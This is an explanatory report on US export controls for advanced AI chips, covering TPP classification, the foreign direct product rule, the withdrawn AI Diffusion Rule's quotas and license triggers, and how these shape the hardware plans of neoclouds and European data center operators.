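# US export controls on AI chips and the hardware plans of neoclouds and European data center operators

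## How US rules reach a chip installed in Europe

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips determine who may buy and use the most advanced processors for training and running AI models. The first ones date from October 2022 and targeted China. The controls have since expanded to cover chips that the manufacturer TSMC makes in Taiwan and other companies install in Norway or Finland. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them within the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much older and longer code on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

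Most AI chips in European data centers arrived there without a US license, but they remain subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even after installation. For an operator in Norway, the rules therefore matter less at purchase than later, when it chooses customers, sells old equipment or changes owners.

### Neoclouds and their dependence on Nvidia

Many of the large buyers are neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips in bulk and rent out their computing power. Examples include CoreWeave in the United States, Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain. Neoclouds have little besides their chips, sites and contracts, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also rent out AI chips, have profits from other businesses to help pay for construction.

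A neocloud typically starts a project by securing a grid connection and a building, its own or a landlord's. It then looks for a large customer, such as an AI developer or a big cloud company short of capacity. That customer signs up for several years and usually must pay whether or not it uses the machines. The contract allows the neocloud to borrow. Lenders rely on the customer's future payments and often take the chips as security, as they did in 2023 when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia processors. The neocloud orders its servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them around Nvidia's chips, and may wait many months for delivery. It rents any capacity the main customer doesn't take to smaller customers, by the month or by the hour.

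This business model is sensitive to export rules because it depends on a few tenants. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Chips also lose value quickly as new generations arrive. The operator still has to repay the loan on a rack that waits half a year for a license, or that stands idle because the intended tenant turns out to be barred. The chips are also worth less as collateral if the rules limit who could buy them from the lender after a default.

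Nearly all neoclouds depend on Nvidia. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia has developed since 2007, and customers who rent by the hour want machines that run their existing code. Nvidia also supplies the links that let the 72 chips in a rack work as one computer. Google and Amazon design rival chips but use them mainly in their own data centers. AMD sells its chips to other operators, including some neoclouds. But AMD is also an American company and its chips fall under the same controls, so a European operator that switches from Nvidia to AMD is still subject to US law. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists AMD's MI325X alongside Nvidia's H200 among the products covered by a January 2026 licensing rule.

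### Chip categories and total processing performance

Every item on the US control list has a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. Within 3A090, paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, paragraph b a less powerful group, and paragraph c the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A server can also fall under another code because of other features, such as encryption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added ".z" paragraphs to nine other codes. An encrypting server with a controlled chip now has a code such as 5A002.z, and the chip rules still apply to it.

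What puts a chip in 3A090 is mostly its total processing performance, or TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph a. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if it packs that performance tightly enough onto the silicon, a condition that stops a manufacturer from splitting one large processor into several small ones. The formula is short:

TPP = dense operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

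The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. AI chips can work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers and are faster with shorter ones, so the formula gives a separate result for each format, and the highest one counts. The regulation writes the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. Each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Datasheets already count these as two operations, so the short version of the formula uses the datasheet figure without doubling it.

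The US rules count dense operations, but manufacturers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure, which a chip reaches only when it can skip some of the numbers in a calculation. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) treats the dense figure as the true performance of the hardware and warns that sparsity tends to make a neural network less accurate, though Qualcomm sells chips and has its own reasons for preferring one measure. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying it by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800.

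The same calculation for later hardware, again with the figures in Nvidia's datasheets, gives these results:

| Hardware | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 14,000 to 15,000 | 4 | 56,000 to 60,000 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300 chips | 1,080,000 | 4 | 4,320,000 |
| Rubin | 35,000 to 50,000 | 4 | 140,000 to 200,000 |

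The B300's TPP is a range because Nvidia runs the chip somewhat faster in the GB300 rack, which joins it to Nvidia's own CPUs, than in ordinary eight-chip servers. Nvidia presented Rubin, its newest generation, in January 2026 and planned deliveries for the second half of the year. The company gives one 4-bit performance figure for training models and a higher one for running them, and Rubin's TPP depends on which of the two counts as dense.

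All of these chips are far above the 4,800 TPP threshold, so the classification of current hardware is never in doubt. TPP matters to buyers of this hardware mainly because other rules use it to set quantities. For example, the 12 million of aggregate TPP in the November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies equals 200 B300 chips, or fewer than three racks.

TPP is a crude measure because it records a chip's theoretical peak and leaves out memory and networking, on which the real speed of a large cluster depends. At 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is hardly faster than the B200 and would have a TPP of 40,000 at most. Its higher rating comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running finished models than for training new ones. A quota or threshold set in TPP therefore allows fewer B300s than B200s, even for a customer whose work gains little from the newer chip. BIS has begun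 to consider more than TPP. According to Baker McKenzie, the January 2026 rule combines a ceiling of 21,000 TPP with a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 falls under both limits, while the B200 far exceeds the TPP ceiling.

### How a chip from Taiwan comes under US law

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a rack shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Norway may never pass through the United States. It is still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, section 734.9 of the EAR, describe two ways the rule can cover an advanced chip or server.

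The first route depends on the chip's design. A foreign-made chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. The second route depends on the factory and covers more chips. A chip qualifies if the plant that makes it, or even one "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including machines that only test the chips. The leading chip factories all use American machines, so practically every advanced AI chip qualifies, whoever designed it.

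US rules also reach chips designed in Europe. If a start-up in Paris or Munich wants TSMC to make its AI processor, TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the start-up has "approved" or "authorized" designer status. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced this presumption to help manufacturers tell whose chips they are making. Companies can overcome the presumption, but in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to do so for designers from certain countries.

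Until January 2025 the rule also had a geographical limit. The BIS text of November 2024 applied it to advanced chips bound for particular groups of countries, or for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. It did not cover a Taiwanese-made chip on its way to a Norwegian company in Norway. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced, extended the scope to all destinations. BIS formally withdrew most of that plan in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This matters to European operators because controls on what a data center does with its chips can apply only if the chips are subject to the EAR.

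An item that is subject to the EAR is under US jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a license. That depends on the transaction, and the EAR distinguish three kinds. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as sending a rack from Taiwan to Norway, even if the rack has never been in the United States. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. If a neocloud near Narvik sells its old H200s to a firm in Oslo, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the neocloud has to check the buyer against the US rules.

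A Norwegian company with no office in the United States has a practical reason to comply, which is that it will want more chips. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the agency threatens foreign persons who take part in evasion with blacklisting and temporary export bans. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new license requirements of their own. (The document speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips where earlier ones had "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.)

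### Four triggers of a license requirement

Any delivery of advanced chips to certain countries needs a US license, whoever the customer is. As of December 2026, these are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two US lists of partner countries. Group D:4 includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might be passed on to China. Norway and Finland are in none of these groups, so a delivery to either country does not need a license because of its destination.

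*Headquarters.* A company needs a license for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese group's Norwegian subsidiary therefore needs one. The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, but some in the industry doubted that it still applied after BIS moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule and then declined to enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the requirement had stayed in force throughout. Until further notice, BIS is allowing legitimate data center operators to keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already have.

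This test is harder for sellers and landlords to apply than a list of countries, because they must trace a company's ownership to the ultimate owner. A takeover can also change the result. If a Chinese group bought a Norwegian neocloud, the neocloud's next order would need a license even if its site, staff and customers stayed the same.

The same principle can work in a company's favor. In the five newly added countries, BIS exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports the deliveries. A British or Dutch neocloud therefore needs a license to build in Malaysia, while an American rival does not. The rule makes no such difference within Europe, but it gives American providers an advantage in markets where European providers might hope to expand.

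*End use.* A license can be required because of how someone intends to use the chips, wherever they are. Older end-use controls cover purposes such as weapons and military intelligence. The control that matters most to neoclouds took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a license for chips used to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS had advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, a data center in Norway could rent a Chinese company chips that it could not have sold to the same company, because the chips stayed in Norway and the tenant received only the results of its calculations.

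The control depends on "knowledge", which the EAR defines broadly. The term includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The control also applies after delivery. If an operator installs its chips for a German customer and later gives the capacity to a Chinese one, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator has to obtain a license for it.

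*Listed parties.* BIS also keeps an Entity List. Exports to organizations on it need a license, which BIS usually refuses. Listed organizations can be based anywhere, including Europe. Other controls still apply to unlisted companies, so searching the list is only part of the check.

Any one of these triggers is enough to require a license. A British neocloud that installs GB300 racks in Norway and rents them to Microsoft sets off none of the triggers. It would need a license to sell the racks to the Norwegian arm of a Chinese company, and it may need one to rent them to that company, depending on the amount of computing involved. It would also need a license to move the racks to Malaysia, even if Microsoft remained the only tenant, unless the exemption for American end users covered the shipment.

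BIS reported in 2023 that one commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand the chip rules, and expected smaller firms and foreign multinationals to give up lawful business out of caution. The agency disagreed, but it simplified the 3A090 calculation and added warning signs for exporters to look for. The confusion that BIS had to clear up in May 2026 suggests the commenter had a point. Large American cloud companies have export lawyers on staff, but a new, fast-growing neocloud may find it cheaper to turn away every customer with a Chinese connection than to find out which ones it could lawfully serve.

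### Licenses, exceptions and review policies

Some transactions that would otherwise need a license are allowed under a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Notified Advanced Computing, an exception BIS created in 2023, covers certain less powerful or consumer-oriented chips and sometimes requires the seller to notify the agency first. Another exception, which remained after the November 2026 changes, covers chip manufacturing. Neither is a general way to deliver racks of B300s to a customer who would otherwise need a license.

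Everyone else has to apply for a license, and their chances depend on which review policy covers their case. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. This was its policy from 2023 for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau, as long as the customer had no headquarters or parent in those places. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, which few do. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives BIS the most discretion.

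These policies can treat similar transactions differently. Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to all sales of advanced chips to China. It then moved US exports of the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to a long list of conditions. According to Baker McKenzie, the presumption of denial stayed in place for reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips, and for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. An American seller of H200s could therefore hope for a license to supply a customer in Shanghai, while a Norwegian reseller with identical chips could expect a refusal. The American seller could also expect a refusal if the chips were for the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Oslo. Applications under the new end-use control get case-by-case review, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a large cluster in Norway than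 of owning one.

The application ties the license to a particular deal. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, the rules in August 2026 required the applicant to submit a purchase order or equivalent contract, which could be conditional on approval, and to state the total TPP of the goods. BIS would then generally limit the license to the quantity in the order. A neocloud that ordered 100 GB300 racks for a country with a license requirement would have declared 432 million TPP, and could not have counted on the same license to cover 50 more racks.

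## 2022 to May 2025: from controls on China to quotas for most of the world, and their withdrawal

BIS issued the first chip controls on October 7, 2022. They covered shipments to China, including Hong Kong, and were extended to Macau in January 2023. European data centers could still buy any chip Nvidia sold. In January 2025, BIS published a rule that would have limited how much AI computing capacity Portugal, Poland and most other countries could install. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

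### Nvidia's chips for China and the 2023 rule

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS calculated the score much as it now calculates TPP. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training AI models, reached both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

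A chip that stayed below either limit was exempt, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips. The A800, which it introduced for the Chinese market in November 2022, calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Slow links hamper training, where thousands of chips constantly share results, but good engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

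In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the definition and added the test of performance density. Exports of the A800 and H800 now required licenses. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. It sold the H20 in China until the US government began requiring licenses for it in April 2025.

The 2023 rule also changed which buyers needed a license. To keep Chinese companies from obtaining chips through dealers in other countries, BIS extended the license requirement to country groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and to the rest of D:5. It also adopted the headquarters test, which applied the requirement to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. These changes had little effect on European-owned operators ordering chips for sites at home. At the start of January 2025, a neocloud could equip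 a site in Lisbon or Warsaw as freely as one in Oslo.

### Three groups of countries

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule introduced a license requirement for advanced chips in every country but relaxed it much more for some countries than for others.

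The most favored countries were the United States and 18 partners, listed in the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Ten of the partners were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were Norway, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the D:5 countries and Macau, and gave every remaining country a quota.

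The remaining countries included 17 of the 27 EU members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004, including Poland, Czechia, Romania and the Baltic states. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, also received a quota. Poland and Estonia are NATO allies, and Poland was on the US partner list A:5.

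A license exception allowed unlimited deliveries within the favored group, but only to companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also there. Poland was outside the group, so a Polish company building a cluster in Germany would have needed a license, although Covington expected BIS to approve it.

Buyers in the favored group also had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without permission from BIS. They also promised not to rent the chips to such companies for training the most advanced closed AI models. BIS set the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations and exempted models weaker than the best freely available ones. A neocloud in Norway could have rented chips to a Polish start-up for most purposes, but not to train such a model. Once deliveries to a buyer reached 253 million TPP, or about 59 GB300 racks,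 the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

### Quotas and small orders

Each country outside the favored and arms-embargoed groups received the same quota, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, so Malta could have installed as much as India. BIS would generally approve licenses until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. It planned to count only chips licensed from 2025 on, so older installations would not have counted against the quota.

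The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converted the quota to about 50,000 advanced chips, which is correct if the chips are H100s. A government could double its quota by making an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Small orders did not count toward the quota and needed no license. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. It said the overwhelming majority of orders were smaller, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. The same allowance covers only six GB300 racks, which is enough for a research institute but little more than a trial installation for a neocloud. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, and a single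 GB300 rack exceeds that.

To keep buyers from getting around the quota by splitting a large purchase into many small ones, BIS treated all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, still questioned whether the US could stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place small orders.

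### Trusted operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centers in countries with quotas could apply for one of two kinds of status, which BIS developed from a program it had started in 2024. Companies with either status did not need a license for each delivery, and their chips did not count toward the national quota.

Universal validated end users, or UVEUs, could build anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. Only companies from the United States and the 18 favored partners could apply. A UVEU had to keep at least 75% of its computing power, measured in TPP, within the favored group and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American UVEUs also had to keep at least half in the United States.

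A national validated end user, or NVEU, needed separate permission for each country where it wanted to build. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that companies from anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau could apply, with certain limitations. NVEUs faced a fixed ceiling in each country rather than a percentage. Under the schedule in BIS (2025), that ceiling was to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027.

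Under both kinds of status, data centers had to meet security standards equivalent to FedRAMP High, the level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Operators also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains and report their chip inventories to BIS twice a year. A UVEU had to announce each new data center 180 days before the first delivery. An NVEU had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how quickly they responded to signals from nearby servers. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status.

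Much of this would have been familiar to a large American cloud company that already served the US government, but the security certification alone could have been a major project for a young neocloud.

### What a neocloud could have built in Portugal

Suppose that a British neocloud had wanted to install GB300 racks in Portugal. Each B300 chip in such a rack has a TPP of about 60,000, so the Portuguese quota allowed:

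790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200 chips

That is 182 full racks, whose servers would draw roughly 25 megawatts. The country's entire three-year quota would have filled one medium-sized data center. In October 2025, after the rule had been withdrawn, Nscale announced plans for about 12,600 GB300-class chips at a single site in Portugal.

The same quota would have covered 50,000 H100s or 13,200 B300s, but the B300s offer at most two-thirds of the H100s' total 8-bit performance because the B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, the quota would have shrunk to between about 4,000 and 5,600 chips. The figures for 2025 to 2027 were fixed while the chips kept changing, though BIS intended to review those for later years.

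The British company would have had several ways to obtain its chips:

| Route | Limit in Portugal | GB300-class chips | Counts toward Portugal's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | about 450 a year | No |
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP for the whole country | about 13,200 | Yes |
| NVEU status | 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025 | about 26,400 | No |
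| | 4.27 billion TPP by the end of 2026 | about 71,200 | No |
| | 5.06 billion TPP in 2027 | about 84,400 | No |
| UVEU status | 7% of the company's total TPP | depends on the company's size | No |

UVEU status would have helped a neocloud least, although it sounds the most generous. A company with 20,000 B300s worldwide could have placed only 1,400 of them in Portugal. To install 12,600 there, it would have needed 180,000 worldwide. A cloud giant with the equivalent of a million B300s could have placed 70,000 in each of Portugal, Poland and Greece. A start-up whose first data center was in Portugal could not have used the status at all, because that site would have held all of its chips.

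NVEU status suited a smaller company better, because its ceiling did not depend on what the company owned elsewhere. But BIS could have withheld approval until the US and Portuguese governments reached an agreement. One part of the rule says that BIS "may" seek such an agreement, while another seems to require one for companies from countries outside the favored group. A British applicant would at least have avoided that requirement.

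It is less clear what would have happened if the company had applied for an ordinary license after Portugal's quota ran out. Covington expected BIS to approve applications from companies based in favored countries, even for sites outside those countries, and mentioned the quota only for other applicants. BIS stated that all licensed chips counted toward the host country's quota. If both are right, a British neocloud could have used up the Portuguese quota and kept building, while BIS would have refused licenses to a Portuguese competitor.

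The national quota was therefore not a hard limit on computing in Portugal. Total capacity there would have depended mainly on how many operators BIS approved and how quickly. Companies from favored countries would have had more ways to bring in chips than Portuguese companies, and the largest would have been allowed to install the most.

In Norway, the same British neocloud would have had no quota and needed neither status. The rule gave such companies another reason to choose Norway, Finland or Sweden over southern and eastern Europe. An American company with UVEU status would have been somewhat more restricted there than the British one, because it had to match every chip it installed in Norway with at least as much computing power in the United States.

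### The case for the quotas

The Biden administration gave two main reasons for limiting chip exports even to friendly countries. Smugglers had been moving chips to China through third countries, and the administration argued that worldwide licensing and secure, closely monitored operators would make this harder. BIS also warned that advanced AI could help hostile governments and others develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance.

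The second reason was to keep the most important computing in the United States and allied countries. The White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home", meaning the most capable models' training. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the United States led in both AI development and chip design and had to keep that lead, according to DW's *US places fresh export restrictions on AI chips* (2025).

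The quotas make more sense as a way to prevent a country outside the favored group from building a cluster large enough to compete at the frontier than as a way to prevent diversion. A limit of 50,000 chips does not stop anyone from smuggling the first 5,000, and the inspections and inventory reports addressed diversion more directly. Preventing large clusters would also explain the 7% limit, which applied even to operators that BIS had already examined and trusted. Under that aim, Portugal and Estonia could earn a larger quota through good behavior, but not an exemption.

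According to PISM, the administration's official criteria for dividing Europe were a country's export controls and how closely its policies matched US security and foreign policy interests. PISM found the selection unclear and questioned the omission of so many EU members, as well as Israel and Switzerland.

### Objections from Europe and the industry

On the day of publication, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and asked that all member states be allowed to buy advanced AI chips without limits. Members of the European Parliament argued in February that the rule threatened the EU's single market. A French company can normally move servers from Lyon to Bratislava without permission, but under the rule, moving advanced AI servers there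 would have been a reexport that needed a license, another exception or a trusted status.

Polish politicians protested more loudly than most. President Andrzej Duda complained that his country had ended up in "the second basket", in a statement translated by Small Wars Journal (2025). The Polish embassy asked Washington to explain the decision, the news agency PAP reported in *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the restrictions "completely thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025).

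The immediate damage to Poland would have been small. PISM estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, mostly at universities and research centers, and that 50,000 would probably be enough to train an effective generative model. It was concerned about the longer term, when Polish companies would need much larger clusters to build leading models and the 7% limit would discourage foreign cloud companies from building in Poland. Polish users could still have rented chips in Germany or Sweden for most work, but Poland would have found it harder to attract data centers and the investment and local control that come with them.

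Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before its publication. In a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025), Nvidia's vice president Ned Finkle called the rule "sweeping overreach" and a "200+ page regulatory morass". Nvidia had an interest in selling as many chips as possible, and it earned more abroad than in the United States.

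Microsoft's position was more unusual because it supported much of the rule. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft endorsed strict requirements for trusted data centers and asked for enough government staff to enforce them, but it wanted the quantity limits removed. Its president, Brad Smith, warned that countries with quotas would look for other suppliers, which would make the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", as quoted in Globes' *Microsoft: Exempt Israel from AI-chip export restrictions* (2025). Few companies would have benefited from UVEU status as much as Microsoft, which makes its opposition to the limits somewhat more credible. The warning about China was harder to judge in early 2025, because Chinese manufacturers could not make enough advanced chips even for their own market.

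### The decision not to enforce the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also adopted the Polish and Estonian governments' main complaint, that the rule would have harmed US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to formally repeal and replace it.

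BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, and two of them affected what European data centers could do with their capacity. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes them. One concerned renting chips to companies based in China or another D:5 country. An operator might need a license if it knew that such a tenant would use its chips to train an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule. The guidance did not clearly cover ordinary commercial training.

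The other document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese chips and the most likely alternative for a country that could not get enough from Nvidia. BIS presumed that Huawei had obtained several of these chips by violating US export controls, so anyone who bought or used them risked violating the controls too. This warning also applied to European operators, which no longer faced a quota on American chips.

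For a neocloud planning a site in Portugal, the older rules continued to apply in the short term, as Kirkland & Ellis explained, and they required no license unless the buyer, its parent or the intended use raised a problem. Nobody outside the government knew when the replacement would appear or whether it would bring back quotas. A company that ordered racks in June 2025 for delivery the following spring could not be sure which rules would apply when the racks arrived, and its lenders faced the same uncertainty over the several years of a loan.

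The legal text added to the confusion because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but left it in the regulations until November 2026. A license requirement therefore still formally applied to every country. Morrison Foerster describes a continuing "lack of clarity" about the older policies that the rule had restated, such as the headquarters test.

Kirkland & Ellis noted speculation that governments would now negotiate their access to chips with Washington one by one. Such talks might get Portugal and Poland better terms than the quotas, but access could also depend on what each government was able to offer in return.

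## May 2025 to mid-2026: licenses by negotiation, GB300 approvals and priority for US buyers

After BIS shelved the quotas in May 2025, companies in Europe could again buy Nvidia's newest chips in any quantity. Companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses, which their governments negotiated with the Trump administration. BIS wrote few new rules for either region over the following year. Its main new rule, in January 2026, concerned sales to China. It also gave priority to American buyers but not European ones.

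### What a European buyer needed

Covington (2026) explained that BIS now enforced the license requirement only for deliveries to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for buyers covered by the headquarters test. An ordinary neocloud in Norway, Britain or the EU did not have to apply to BIS for a license. Poland and Portugal, which would have had quotas, were treated the same as Germany.

The buyer still had to answer the seller's questions about who ultimately owned it, where the racks would go and who would use them. In May 2025, BIS had given sellers a list of warning signs of smuggling, including a customer whose data center lacked the power or cooling for the chips it was ordering. A young neocloud with an unfinished building could easily fit that description, so it helped to have the lease and the grid agreement ready to show.

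This access was less secure than it looked because it depended on BIS's decision not to enforce a rule it had not repealed. BIS could have reversed that decision without writing a new rule.

### Guidance on tenants and Chinese-owned buyers

In May 2025, BIS warned cloud companies about Chinese and other D:5 tenants that train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also applied to sellers that supplied a cloud company with chips for such training, and to Americans who helped with it, wherever the chips were. It therefore matters to European neoclouds with American engineers or managers.

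A neocloud near Narvik could still rent a cluster to a Chinese retailer that wanted to train a shopping assistant. A tenant that sold software to both shops and the Chinese army was a harder case, because a cloud company usually can't see what its customers are training. The company could ask the tenant, and not asking was risky because BIS defines knowledge broadly.

Chinese-owned companies that wanted to buy chips outright were subject to the headquarters test. BIS confirmed this in its guidance of May 31, 2026, after a year of doubt in the industry. In January, Covington had already described the test as still in force, so sellers with good legal advice probably applied it throughout that year.

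The guidance also affected past sales. Suppose a German reseller delivered B300 servers to a Chinese group's Frankfurt subsidiary in the autumn of 2025. The sale required a license, although BIS confirmed this more than half a year later. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies in this position to consider reporting the sale to BIS voluntarily. Under BIS's temporary relief for legitimate data center operators, the subsidiary could keep using the servers, but its next order would need a license, which BIS would probably refuse.

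### GB300s for the Gulf

Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licenses because both countries are in Country Group D:4. BIS officially reviewed most applications under a presumption of approval, but large orders still depended on talks between governments.

Microsoft was among the first companies to receive licenses. In November 2025, it announced that the Biden administration had allowed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s to the UAE. It also said that the Commerce Department had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, this time including GB300s. On November 19, 2025, the department approved sales to two local companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)".

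The approvals are easier to compare in TPP:

| Buyer | Announced quantity | Approximate TPP | Equivalent in GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, under Biden | 21,500 A100s | 107 million | 25 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 302 million | 70 |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 486 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 486 |

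The figures for Microsoft assume that it used TPP to convert its chips into A100 equivalents. Those for G42 and Humain assume that the department counted individual B300 chips. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two B300s and one Nvidia CPU. If the department meant modules, the quantities double. Even on the lower count, each company's approval was more than two and a half times the three-year quota the AI Diffusion Rule had planned for a whole country. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* called the approvals a significant shift from the Biden administration's policy.

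Microsoft said it had met strict cybersecurity and national security conditions to obtain its licenses. It also announced that its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including its investment in G42. The Commerce Department cited "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain but did not publish them. BIS was still discussing them with both companies when the department announced the approvals.

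The department's statement mentions no investment conditions, but it refers to broader agreements between the United States and the two Gulf states. In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. A Norwegian neocloud that ordered the same racks for Narvik did not have to invest in the United States or report to BIS on its security.

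In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman (2026) describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" that took shape during Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. He argues that clear security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the approvals a milestone in the UAE's partnership with the US (*US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, The National, 2025).

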